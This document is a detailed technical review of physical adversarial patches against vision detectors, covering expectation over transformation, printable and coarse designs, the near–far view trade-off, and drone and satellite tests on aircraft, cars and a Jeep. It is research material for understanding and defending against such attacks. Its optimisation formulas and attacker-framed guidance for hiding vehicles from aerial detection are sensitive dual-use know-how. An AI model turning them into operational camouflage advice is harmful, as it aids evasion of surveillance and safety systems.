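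Varying the scale favours details large enough to survive in the smallest view. Rotation within the image plane matters most for roof patterns. Perspective is harder to simulate because the far edge of a tilted surface shrinks more than its near edge. Rendering a three-dimensional object reproduces this automatically, but a flat patch needs a separate perspective transformation, which some attackers leave out. Thys and colleagues rotate their patch by up to 20 degrees either way and vary its size, brightness, contrast and noise, but they do not tilt it.

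Random changes in brightness penalise patterns that need exact colour values and favour those that rely on contrast between areas. Multiplying brightness by 0.5 halves the contrast, as haze does over 1.8 kilometres when visibility is 10 kilometres. At 5 kilometres, 14 per cent of the contrast remains, so an attacker preparing for that distance would have to include brightness factors down to 0.14. Noise hides small differences in colour, so it favours bold contrasts.

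Athalye and colleagues treat the printer's colour errors as one more random transformation, so the pattern has to work over a range of wrong colours. This suited their 3D printer, whose colours varied from one print to the next. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed adversarial spectacle frames and introduced the more common solution, a penalty on colours that the printer cannot reproduce. Thys and colleagues calculate it as

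L_nps = Σ min |p − c|

where the sum runs over all texels p and the minimum picks out the nearest printable colour c. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, instead multiply the distances to all the printable colours. Both versions are zero for a colour that the printer can match exactly. The product can become too small to influence the optimiser, however: thirty printable colours at a distance of 0.5 give 0.5³⁰, or about a billionth.

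The smoothness penalty, also from Sharif and colleagues, adds up the differences between neighbouring texels:

L_tv = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

The penalty for a chequerboard of single black and white texels is 1.41 per texel. If the squares are 8 texels wide, only the texels along their edges contribute, and the average falls to 0.24. The penalty therefore favours coarse patterns, but it measures coarseness in texels regardless of range, so a pattern with a low penalty can still be too fine for a distant camera to resolve.

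### The answer to the viewpoint argument

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that changes in distance and angle would defeat physical attacks on moving cars. A week later, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile. He altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, about 0.6 pixels across Inception v3's 299-pixel input width, restored the correct label. But a picture optimised over random scales, rotations, shifts and noise was still misclassified under new random transformations of the same kinds.

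In the first version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues compared three ways of making a classifier label the cat image as an oil filter at zooms from 1 to 5. Ordinary optimisation worked only at the original size. Optimising over zooms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produced an image that worked at those zooms but not between them. EOT, which drew zooms at random from the whole range, worked across that range.

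They later extended the method to solid objects. They optimised a turtle's surface so that Inception v3 would label it a rifle, and a baseball's surface so that the model would label it an espresso. They then printed both objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Test | Views | Share labelled as the attacker intended |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered pictures, simulated | Scale 0.9 to 1.4, rotation up to 22.5° | 96.4% |
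| 200 altered objects, simulated | Any rotation, distance 2.5 to 3.0 | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% |

The turtle is strong evidence that an attack can still work when the viewing angle changes. In most of the views where the classifier did not output the intended label, it still output a wrong one, often something related to the intended label, such as "revolver" or "holster". The evidence about distance is weaker. The simulated camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 3 in the printed test by Lu and colleagues, and Athalye and colleagues did not measure the distances or angles of their photographs.

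Eykholt and colleagues argued in the same year that simulated transformations can miss physical effects, so they added real photographs of stop signs, taken at various distances and angles and in different light, to the views the optimiser sampled. Their black and white stickers caused a sign classifier to label a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 test photographs, taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The attack also worked in 85 per cent of the frames sampled from a video that started about 76 metres away. At that distance a 76-centimetre sign spans 10 milliradians, the same as a 2-metre panel at 200 metres. Photographs take time to collect, and an attacker preparing for an aerial camera would have to take them from the air.

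In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos from Eykholt and colleagues' experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues pointed out that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every image to the sign before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and tilt. A detector must locate the sign on its own, and its bounding boxes are seldom exact.

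Cropping affected the stickers' success rate, which fell from 100 to about 70 per cent for one classifier and from 80 to about 60 per cent for another when Eykholt and colleagues tried looser, partly random crops. But they had optimised the stickers against classifiers, so their failure against detectors may reflect poor transfer as much as changes in view.

Lu and colleagues also questioned, on theoretical grounds, whether a pattern could work over a range of angles and distances. The network's errors would have to be consistent across all those views, and the researchers saw no clear reason to expect that. One explanation they considered, but thought unproven, is that training on many views of an object leads a network to treat those views alike, even when it is wrong.

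Chen and colleagues used EOT against a detector the following year. They placed each printed, altered sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres, filming with a phone. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. The table shows its results for the altered signs.

| Sign designed to look like | Frames | Stop sign | Something else | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
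| A person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| A sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Lu and colleagues had proposed a majority vote over successive frames as a safeguard, but it would have failed against all three signs. The test covers one detector, to which the attackers had full access, and one flat object, whose shape they knew in advance.

### From one object to many

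In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues removed the dependence on a known object by averaging over scenes and positions as well as transformations. The result is a universal patch, a single fixed pattern that must work on many objects, scenes and views. They optimised it to make classifiers label any photograph "toaster", and did not require it to resemble anything. In one test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but changed the label to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the printed patch was placed beside the banana.

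A picture of a real toaster was much less effective at the same size, so the effect came mainly from the optimised design. Brown and colleagues note that their patch has to be much larger than an attack fitted to a single image, because it must work across many images.

Thys and colleagues applied the idea to people, who vary far more than stop signs because of their clothes, poses and sizes. They used the detector they were attacking to locate the people in each photograph and pasted the patch relative to its boxes, so they needed no hand-labelled images. An attacker could use the same procedure on footage from the place under surveillance, which Thys and colleagues expect would work better than a general collection of photographs.

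Simulators offer another way to widen the sample. *Talk Proposal* (2019) describes how ShapeShifter's developers had to alternate between designing, printing and testing, because EOT requires an accurate model of the real transformations. It proposes using the driving simulator CARLA to reduce this work. Liang and colleagues' vehicle camouflage is a later example of simulator use.

In satellite and aerial images, the size of the target varies for two reasons: aircraft differ in size, and images differ in ground sample distance. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, handle both by fitting the patch to each aircraft during optimisation. If the aircraft's box is w pixels wide, the patch is

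√((w/4)^α)

pixels wide, and the same rule sets its height. With α = 2, the patch is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the box, so it covers a sixteenth of the area. On a real airfield, each size of aircraft would need its own size of print.

The patch lowered a YOLOv3 detector's average precision for aircraft from 93.1 to 44.9 per cent on one image set, from 88.1 to 64.2 on another and from 92.0 to 71.8 on a third. The tests were digital and did not include an unoptimised patch of the same size for comparison, so part of the drop may come just from covering the aircraft.

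Lu, Li and colleagues also compared designs with different numbers of texels on the first collection. Average precision was 62.3 per cent with 10 by 10 texels, 44.9 with 30 by 30 and 49.0 with 50 by 50. The software rescales every design to fit the aircraft, so the comparison varied only the number of texels, although they present it as a test of patch size. With α = 2, an aircraft would have to be 120 pixels wide for the image to show 30 texels across the patch. Finer designs would mostly add detail that the rescaling removes.

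### Patterns built from large blocks

The superpixel patches that Bagley and colleagues published in November 2025 build coarseness into the design. At every step, the optimiser forms the single-colour blocks before it applies random changes in rotation, scale, brightness, contrast and noise. These are the digital results against YOLOv2, the detector used in the optimisation:

| Patch | Average precision for people |
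|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random pixels | 92% |
| Thys and colleagues | 25% |
| Thys and colleagues, no printability penalty | 45% |
| Blocks formed only after optimisation | 31% |
| 4,000 blocks | 22% |
| 3,600 blocks | 16% |

Forming the blocks afterwards gave no benefit, which supports the basic idea of EOT that the optimiser has to work with the degraded pattern from the start. The size of the improvement is less certain. Removing the printability penalty should not weaken a patch in a digital test, yet average precision rose by 20 points, which suggests that results vary considerably between optimisations. Bagley and colleagues also tried block counts from 500 to 4,000 in steps of 100, with three settings for the blocks' shape and two for smoothness, giving them up to 216 patches to choose from, compared with one from Thys and colleagues.

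These blocks are also small for long-range imaging. A square patch with 3,600 blocks has about 60 across its width. Patches with fewer than 1,000 blocks, or about 32 across, were not effective, and using more than 1,000 brought no further gain. A camera needs at least 32 pixels across the patch to show 32 blocks. The 2-metre panel spans 44 pixels in the telephoto image at 5 kilometres, which is above this minimum, but only 7 in the satellite image. The threshold could differ for vehicles and other detectors.

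Bagley and colleagues ran their physical test with the screen and cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They filmed six figures at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, they averaged the highest detection score in each frame and compared the average with the scores for a blank screen and for random noise.

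The superpixel patches lowered the scores more than the patch of Thys and colleagues at most distances and angles. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, but the scores sometimes jumped, and Bagley and colleagues call the performance "erratic". The attack was roughly strongest from the front and often kept some effect at the widest angles. Those angles are moderate, since a patch keeps 71 per cent of its width at 45 degrees and 94 per cent of its height at 20 degrees. When real people moved and turned, both the superpixel patch and the Thys patch failed in most cases.

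### What sampling buys

EOT makes a pattern tolerant of the variation that the attacker sampled, but often not of variation outside that range. Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person during optimisation, and it was off centre in the cases where it failed. Chen and colleagues did not simulate perspective. At 60 degrees, Faster R-CNN recognised all three of their bolder signs as stop signs, which they attribute to the missing transformation. But they took only one photograph of each sign at that angle, where the sign appears half as wide, and that narrowing would weaken any pattern.

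A defender gains little by shifting or rescaling images at random before detection, because the attacker can sample those changes too. Athalye and colleagues report that EOT has defeated several published defences of this kind.

Sampling a condition helps only if the image retains some of the pattern. When a whole panel falls within one image pixel, all its texels have the same weight in M and receive the same gradient, so the optimiser can change only the panel's average colour. The 2-metre panel spans just 0.3 pixels at 5 kilometres from the wide-angle drone camera, so sampling even a million such views would add no detail to the design. In the telephoto image, the panel covers about 1,900 pixels, and an optimiser that samples the right haze and blur can still shape whatever contrast remains among them.

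## What expectation over transformation cannot do

Expectation over transformation (EOT) cannot recover detail the camera loses, and it must produce one pattern for all the simulated views. That pattern can do well on average yet always fail in some views, and the simulated views may not match the real ones.

### Different patterns that produce the same image

If two patterns produce the same image at long range, the detector gives them the same score, so the optimiser has no basis for choosing between them. Athalye and colleagues write the rendered image as M·p + b, so any two patterns p and q with M·p = M·q produce the same image. A fine chequerboard and a plain grey sheet are such a pair at long range. If the grey sheet doesn't hide the vehicle, the chequerboard won't either, however many distant views the optimiser samples.

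The two sheets still look different up close, so an attacker can add fine detail for close cameras without changing the image that a distant camera records. This helps when one pattern has to work at both ranges.

### One pattern for every view

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that an adversarial pattern is most effective at one particular distance and weakens at others. EOT can widen the range over which it works, but a single pattern can never beat a set of patterns that each suit one distance:

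min_p E[J(p, τ)] ≥ E[min_p J(p, τ)]

J(p, τ) is again the attack loss, here for pattern p under viewing conditions τ. The left side is the lowest average loss a single pattern can achieve, and the right side is the average loss of an attacker who could switch to the best pattern for each view. A single pattern can do no better in any view than the best pattern for that view, so it can do no better on average. The two sides are equal only if one pattern is best in almost every view.

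Suppose a near camera and a far camera photograph the same vehicle, and a detector reports the vehicle whenever its score is at least 0.5. The attacker can paint one area of the vehicle in any shade c, from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The scores are

near: 0.55 + 0.2c

far: 0.55 − 0.2c

Black paint lowers the near score to 0.35 but raises the far score to 0.75, and white paint does the opposite. Mid-grey leaves both at 0.55, so the detector finds the vehicle in both images. The average is 0.55 for every shade, but an attacker who could repaint the vehicle between photographs could lower both scores to 0.35.

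### Separating coarse and fine detail

Now divide the area into a left half of shade a and a right half of shade b. The far camera blurs the halves together, so its score depends only on their mean, m = (a + b)/2. The near camera resolves them, and its score also depends on half their difference, d = (a − b)/2:

near: 0.55 + 0.2m − 0.4d

far: 0.55 − 0.2m

| Left half | Right half | Near score | Far score | Average |
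|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| White | White | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| White | Black | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| White | Mid-grey | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The best average for a single pattern is now 0.35. An attacker who could repaint would achieve 0.15 for the near camera and 0.35 for the far one, an average of 0.25. Fine detail has therefore halved the gap between the two averages, from 0.20 to 0.10. A gap remains because the coarse and fine parts of the design share the same limited range of shades. Painting both halves white works best for the far camera, but leaves no difference between them for the near camera to record.

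EOT would select white and black because that pair has the lowest average, even though the detector still finds the vehicle in the far image. White and mid-grey has a higher average but hides the vehicle from both cameras.

Cheng and colleagues encountered the same conflict when designing a patch to hide people at distances of 4 to 40 metres. They optimised two patches with the same settings, starting from different random designs. One worked better at short range and the other at long range, and their average success rates in simulation were only 43 and 56 per cent.

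To ease the conflict, they used smaller pieces of the pattern for the near views, which reduced those views' influence on the overall design. They also split the optimisation into two stages. The first used more distant views to settle the coarse design. The second used more near views to add fine detail and penalised changes to the coarse design. Together these steps raised the average success rate in simulation to 73 per cent.

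An earlier solution, in *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), was to optimise one pattern for long distances and another for short ones, then nest them in a single print. The paper used this for attacks that make a detector report an object that isn't there, and tested its attacks at 1 to 25 metres.

A screen avoids the problem differently, because the inequality applies only to a pattern that cannot change. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes "dynamic" patches that switch between designs as the camera's position changes, with several screens to cover several cameras. The attacker then needs to know roughly where the camera is, and two cameras that view the same screen still receive the same pattern.

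### A patch made for a single photograph

The inequality does not give the size of the loss. Shrestha and colleagues measured it by comparing universal patches with patches that were each made for a single image. They attacked SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model that labels every pixel of an image.

Shrestha and colleagues used 24 simulated images of two pickup trucks seen from directly overhead, all of which the model had recognised without a patch. For each image, they optimised a 2-metre patch in 300 steps, once with a free choice of pixel colours and once with limits on colour, detail and design that made the patch printable. They made the universal patches from 855 views of other vehicles.

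| Patch | Vehicles missed | Vehicle pixels lost under the patch | Vehicle pixels lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image, free pixels | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| One per image, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Universal, free pixels | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |

The last column is the clearest measure of the design's effect because it excludes the part of the vehicle that the patch covers. Universality, the requirement that the patch work on every image, cut the free-pixel figure from 47 to 6.5 per cent, while the printing limits alone cut it to 26. With both in force, the patch had little effect outside the area it covered.

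Shrestha and colleagues call the patches made for single images "an upper bound, not an attack". To use one, an attacker would have to know the exact image before the camera took it, including the camera's position, the light and the background. They would then have to print a patch for that one frame and replace it before the next. Shrestha and colleagues also left printing errors out of the optimisation and tested each patch on the same image used to make it.

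The universal patches performed poorly even on the views used to make them, so the unfamiliar pickups were not the only reason they failed. After 1,000 steps, a universal free-pixel patch removed 3.3 per cent of vehicle pixels beyond its edges in those views and 2.2 per cent in new ones. Unequal optimisation may explain part of the gap between universal and single-image patches, since each single-image patch had 300 steps for one view and the universal patch had 3,000 steps for 855. Longer optimisation helped a little, with the figure reaching 3.6 per cent after 3,000 steps in tests on a broader set of views. That is still far below 47 per cent, but the comparison covers only one model and two simulated trucks, and the gap could be different for a detector that draws boxes.

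### Views hidden in an average

A 90 per cent success rate can mean that a pattern fails in a random tenth of frames, or that it always fails from one side of the vehicle. The second case is much worse for the attacker, because a camera that passes along that side gets a long, unbroken series of detections.

*AdvScene* proposes measuring a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds. Software converts photographs of a real scene, taken from many positions, into a three-dimensional model made of small, semi-transparent blobs of colour. It then attaches the finished patch to an object in the model and renders the scene from new positions without changing the patch.

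To check these renderings, the researchers stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs per scene. They then recreated the same views, first with the three-dimensional model and then by warping a flat copy of the patch to fit the view and pasting it onto the image. Many attackers use the second method to simulate views for EOT. The table shows how often an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

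| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Three-dimensional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
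| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

The printed patch's success rate averaged 45 per cent but ranged from almost zero to 67 per cent. The patch almost never worked in close views at more than 45 degrees, where the flat overlay predicted a success rate of 60 per cent. An attacker who relied on such overlays would have believed that the pattern worked in those views.

*AdvScene* attributes this error to the steep angle, where much of a real patch's area is no longer visible but a flat overlay can still look as it would from the front. The printed patch did best at similar angles from 1 to 3 metres, so angle cannot be the whole explanation. The rows may also differ in their mix of the seven objects.

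The three-dimensional model's average also obscures its error at long range. Its average success rate differs from the printed result by less than 1 percentage point, but it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, the range that matters most for a distant camera.

The researchers then used the model on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 road scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. Success was usually highest near the view they had designed the patch for and declined as the view moved away from it. In the road scenes, the envelope was lopsided because a car always passes a roadside sign on the same side. The envelopes also differed between two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, for the same views, so a map of safe positions made with one detector may be wrong for another.

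Other studies contain similar gaps. Cheng and colleagues' patch worked less well at close range, even though it had separate coarse and fine detail. Its success rate averaged 76 per cent across eight distances. It hid people 93 to 98 per cent of the time at 15 to 28 metres, but only 39 per cent of the time at 5 metres and 41 per cent at 9 metres.

*SABER* (2025) tests three-dimensional adversarial objects placed in road scenes, not printed patterns. The attack's success rate was 37 per cent for vehicles within 20 metres, 78 per cent at 20 to 40 metres and 93 per cent at 40 to 60 metres. An attacker trying to hide a vehicle close to the camera would therefore fail most of the time, although the paper describes the performance as consistent across distances.

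### Guessing the viewing conditions

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tested what happens when the sampled views do not match the real ones. They optimised patches to make the image classifier ResNet50 output each of 100 labels, but sampled only part of the range of rotations or sizes. They then pasted the patches into 512 photographs using the full range.

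Patches optimised over a wider range of rotations had a lower peak success rate but a higher average over all angles. Fendley and colleagues suggest that neighbouring parts of the patch need different colours at different angles, so the optimiser produces a compromise that is less effective at any one angle. This is the same trade-off as in the example with the near and far cameras.

Fendley and colleagues found that patches optimised at large sizes worked better when shrunk than small ones did when enlarged, which they attribute to large patches depending less on individual pixels. Long range still limits an attacker, because success dropped sharply once a patch was narrower than about 30 per cent of the image. The 2-metre panel in the telephoto image at 5 kilometres takes up just over 2 per cent. Position mattered much less than size, and patches optimised at random positions worked nearly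 equally well wherever they were placed.

Sampling a very wide range of transformations as a precaution has limited value. In *AdvScene*, patches made without EOT had almost no effect away from the original view. Strong random transformations made patches work over a much wider range of viewing conditions, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain. Most of the benefit came from changes in geometry, such as rotation, perspective and size. Blur and noise alone, or simulated camera processing alone, produced almost none.

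Cheng and colleagues found that too much generic variation can make a patch less effective. They optimised an earlier type of patch with random changes in colour and noise at the original strength, three times that strength and ten times that strength. The printed patches succeeded on average 22, 10 and 8 per cent of the time. Their more accurate simulation of the camera and the air helped far more than wide variation. The resulting patch succeeded 74 per cent of the time on the original phone, and 68 and 72 per cent on two others.

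### How attackers can adapt

An attacker who knows how the camera will approach can sample fewer views. A car must approach a road sign along the lane, and a camera above a gate always views vehicles from much the same angle. With a narrower range, one pattern has to work from fewer views, and the results of Fendley and colleagues suggest that success within that range will rise. However, the pattern may have no effect on a camera outside that range.

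If the attacker cannot rule out any view, they can optimise for the worst one instead of the average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, do this by solving

min_p max_w [Σ wᵢFᵢ(p) − (γ/2)·Σ(wᵢ − 1/K)²]

where Fᵢ is the loss under condition i, K is the number of conditions, and the weights wᵢ are positive or zero and add up to 1. The optimiser alternates between improving the pattern and shifting weight towards the conditions in which it works worst. The constant γ limits how uneven the weights can become. If γ is very large, every condition has the same weight, which is ordinary EOT. If it is zero, only the worst condition counts. In the example with the two cameras, this would replace white and black with white and mid-grey.

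Wang and colleagues compared expectation over transformation (EOT) with the worst-case method on small digital images in six versions each: the original, two mirror images, two changes in brightness or tone, and a cropped version. Against one classifier, EOT succeeded on 85 per cent of all versions, but only 56 per cent of the images fooled the classifier in all six. The worst-case method raised the share that succeeded in all six to 60 per cent without lowering the overall success rate. Its gains across four classifiers ranged from 4 to 7 percentage points.

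That is a modest improvement, and optimising for the worst view can backfire on a real vehicle. If the panel is smaller than a pixel in the most distant view, or the car is recognisable from the side by its tyres, no pattern may work in that view. Optimisation would then focus on a view it cannot improve and neglect the others. To avoid this, an attacker would have to remove such views from the sample first.

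The same method can be applied to an unknown model by replacing the set of views with a set of models. Wang and colleagues attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits at once. With equal weights, only 48 per cent of the altered images fooled all four, because two were harder to attack. Giving those two more weight raised the figure to 90 per cent. However, the attacker knew all four models, so this does not measure transfer to an unknown one.

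Cheng and colleagues measured it with printed patches. They optimised one patch against YOLOv5 alone and another against two versions of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. The table shows average success rates.

| Detector tested | Random patch | Optimised against YOLOv5 | Optimised against two Mask R-CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 5% | 74% | 79% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet version | 7% | 34% | 74% |
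| Mask R-CNN, Swin version | 12% | 29% | 71% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9% | 26% | 77% |
| RetinaNet | 19% | 34% | 87% |
| YOLOv8 | 4% | 49% | 80% |
| Deformable DETR | 6% | 63% | 75% |

The patch made with two models hid people from all five unfamiliar detectors at least 75 per cent of the time. It did slightly better against YOLOv5 than the patch designed for YOLOv5. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the best possible patterns. A real optimiser often stops at a poorer pattern, and a more demanding task can sometimes lead it to a better one. Cheng and colleagues did not test a patch optimised against just one Mask R-CNN, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of model rather than from using two.

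## Tests from the air

Cheng and colleagues photographed their printed patches from the ground, at most 50 metres away. Overhead tests are rarer, and many use no printed pattern. Instead, software either pastes the pattern into real aerial photographs (a digital test) or renders the vehicle, the pattern and the view (a simulated test). Researchers have also put printed patterns on scale models and, in a few cases, on full-size vehicles filmed from above. Only the full-size tests combine real ink, daylight, air and camera movement.

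### Digital patches on aircraft

Drones and satellites produce too many images for people to inspect, so an operator may look only at the places a detector flags. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) proposed patches to keep detectors from flagging aircraft. Camouflage nets are hard to spread over an aircraft because of its size, but a patch needs to cover only a small part of it.

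Their test was digital. They cut satellite and Google Earth images into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, optimised patches against YOLOv2 on 2,200 squares that contained aircraft, and tested them on 850 others. Because aircraft in such images can point in any direction, they rotated the patch through all 360 degrees during optimisation. The resulting designs are mostly circular, so they look similar at every heading.

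The table gives the detector's average precision for aircraft. Adhikari and colleagues counted its detections on the unaltered images as correct, so the figure without a patch is 100 per cent.

| Patch | Width, relative to the aircraft's box | Random noise | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

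The large patch hid aircraft best, but about half of its effect came from covering the middle of the aircraft. The small patch had a quarter of the area, but its design had a stronger effect, 56 points compared with 47 for the large patch. Two patches with about the same total area as the small one worked no better, and a small patch in muted colours was much less effective.

Adhikari and colleagues also shrank the large design to the size of the small one without re-optimising it. The shrunken design lowered average precision by only 24 points more than noise did, less than half the effect of the design made for that size. Shrestha and colleagues cite this study as evidence that patches weaken when viewed from further away, but Adhikari and colleagues varied the patch's size on the aircraft, not the viewing distance.

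At 0.3 metres per pixel, an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan is 120 pixels wide. The small patch would be 12 pixels wide in the image and 3.6 metres wide in reality. This pixel limit applies to a pasted patch, but the patch has not been printed or photographed through the air and a lens. Adhikari and colleagues did not test a printed version, but they expected it to work about as well because printed patches had hidden people at ground level.

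### Full-size patches on cars

Du and colleagues, whose digital weather tests appeared earlier, also printed their patches and put them on real cars. They returned to the same two places and filmed the side street from a balcony 40 metres up and the car park from a drone at 60 metres.

One of the two designs was a sheet of coated paper on the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car. The side-street videos contain 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without, and the car-park videos contain 1,084 with patches and 1,042 without.

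The last column of the table shows how much of a car's average objectness score remained with the patch in place. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Place | Car | Patch | Light | Motion | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 25% |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Shade | Parked | 26% |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Both | Moving | 34% |
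| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Ground | Sun | Parked | 43% |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 29% |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Roof | Shade | Parked | 20% |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Roof | Both | Moving | 29% |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Ground | Sun | Parked | 75% |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 51% |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 75% |
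| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 21% |

In the example images, cars without patches score above 0.9, and the detection threshold is 0.5. From that starting score, the roof patches in the side street would lower a car's average to between about 0.2 and 0.3, while the white car in the car park would still average nearly 0.7. These averages do not show in how many frames the detector missed each car.

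Light and motion made little difference in the side street. The patch on the white car worked somewhat better in shade, and the one on the grey car somewhat worse when the car moved. Whether the pattern was on the roof or the ground mattered more. In digital tests the ground strips reduced scores by an average of 81 per cent, compared with 71 for the roof patch, but once printed they were clearly weaker than the roof patch on both cars. A roof patch moves with the car, but Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only when they lie in the right position relative to it, so small errors in placement or changes in view disrupt them.

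The same two cars, parked in the sun with roof patches, kept at least about twice as much of their score at 60 metres as at 40. This comparison does not isolate the effect of height, because the car park had a different camera and background, closely parked neighbours and a separately optimised patch. *EVD4UAV* (2024) provides 6,284 drone images intended for testing attacks on vehicle detection at different altitudes, but no full-size experiment described here changed only the height.

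Du and colleagues did not film a printed random patch either. The closest comparison is the random roof patch in their digital tests, which lowered scores by 29 per cent in the side street and 51 per cent in the car park. The printed roof patches lowered scores in the side street by 66 to 80 per cent, so the design probably contributed a great deal there. In the car park, scores for the grey and white cars fell by 49 and 25 per cent, no more than with the random patch in the digital tests. The blue car's score fell by 79 per cent, but it was already visibly lower than the others before the attack. The evidence that the design matters is therefore strong for the balcony view of the side street and much weaker for the drone view of the car park.

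It is also unclear how many pixels the patch covered. Du and colleagues trained the detector on a public collection of aerial images at 0.15 metres per pixel, and describe their own images as sufficiently similar. At that resolution, the roof patch would be about 8 by 6 pixels, fewer than Tan and colleagues' T-shirt patches covered when they stopped working. If the detector received the footage at that scale, a patch made for one known view can work with very few pixels.

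### Full-size patches in the desert

A team led by the US research organisation RAND got the opposite result. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the Californian desert. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), with some footage from the drone's climbs and descents. The sun produced glare, the Jeep raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

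The tests covered four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs and failed on overhead images even without a patch. The others were trained further on satellite images, aerial images of cars, or drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. The attack adjusts the patch to increase the detector's total error, which mostly produces false detections on the patch. Sometimes these also cause the detector to miss real objects nearby.

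The next table gives the digital results for patches 160 pixels wide. Each cell shows mean average precision, then mean average recall (the share of real objects found).

| Further training images | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Aerial, cars | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.49 |
| Drone, Humvee | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 |

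In the last row, precision falls sharply while recall hardly changes. The detector still found the Humvee but also reported many objects that did not exist. Such a patch could overload an operator with false alarms but would do little to hide the vehicle.

For the flights, Hartnett and colleagues printed patches on several kinds of paper and on fabric, in sizes up to 4 by 4 feet (1.22 metres square). They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They could not find a frame at any altitude in which a patch worked as intended, though they had expected the attack to fail only above some altitude. The detector kept classifying the Jeep as a truck, and the patches produced no false detections.

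Hartnett and colleagues then looked for a mistake in their procedure. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage worked. Close-up phone photographs of the loose prints also produced many false detections, whereas a photograph of a white wall produced none. But several patches attached to the Jeep again had no effect in a phone photograph. The printed colours could evidently still affect the detector, so the team suspected scale and lighting.

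To test the effect of scale, they took a satellite image in which a digital patch worked and resized either the patch or the background. Shrinking one of them to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed the effect. This is a single illustrated example, but the change is far smaller than those in the flight test.

A patch 160 pixels wide in an image with 0.3 metres per pixel represents an object 48 metres across. Printing it at 1.22 metres shrank it about 40-fold. However, the detector's output depends on the patch's width in pixels, and how much that width shrinks depends on the camera. With the 84-degree field of view used in earlier examples and a frame 1,920 pixels wide, a 1.22-metre patch is about 11 pixels wide from 122 metres up, a fifteenth of its designed width. The Jeep would still be about 40 pixels long, large enough to detect.

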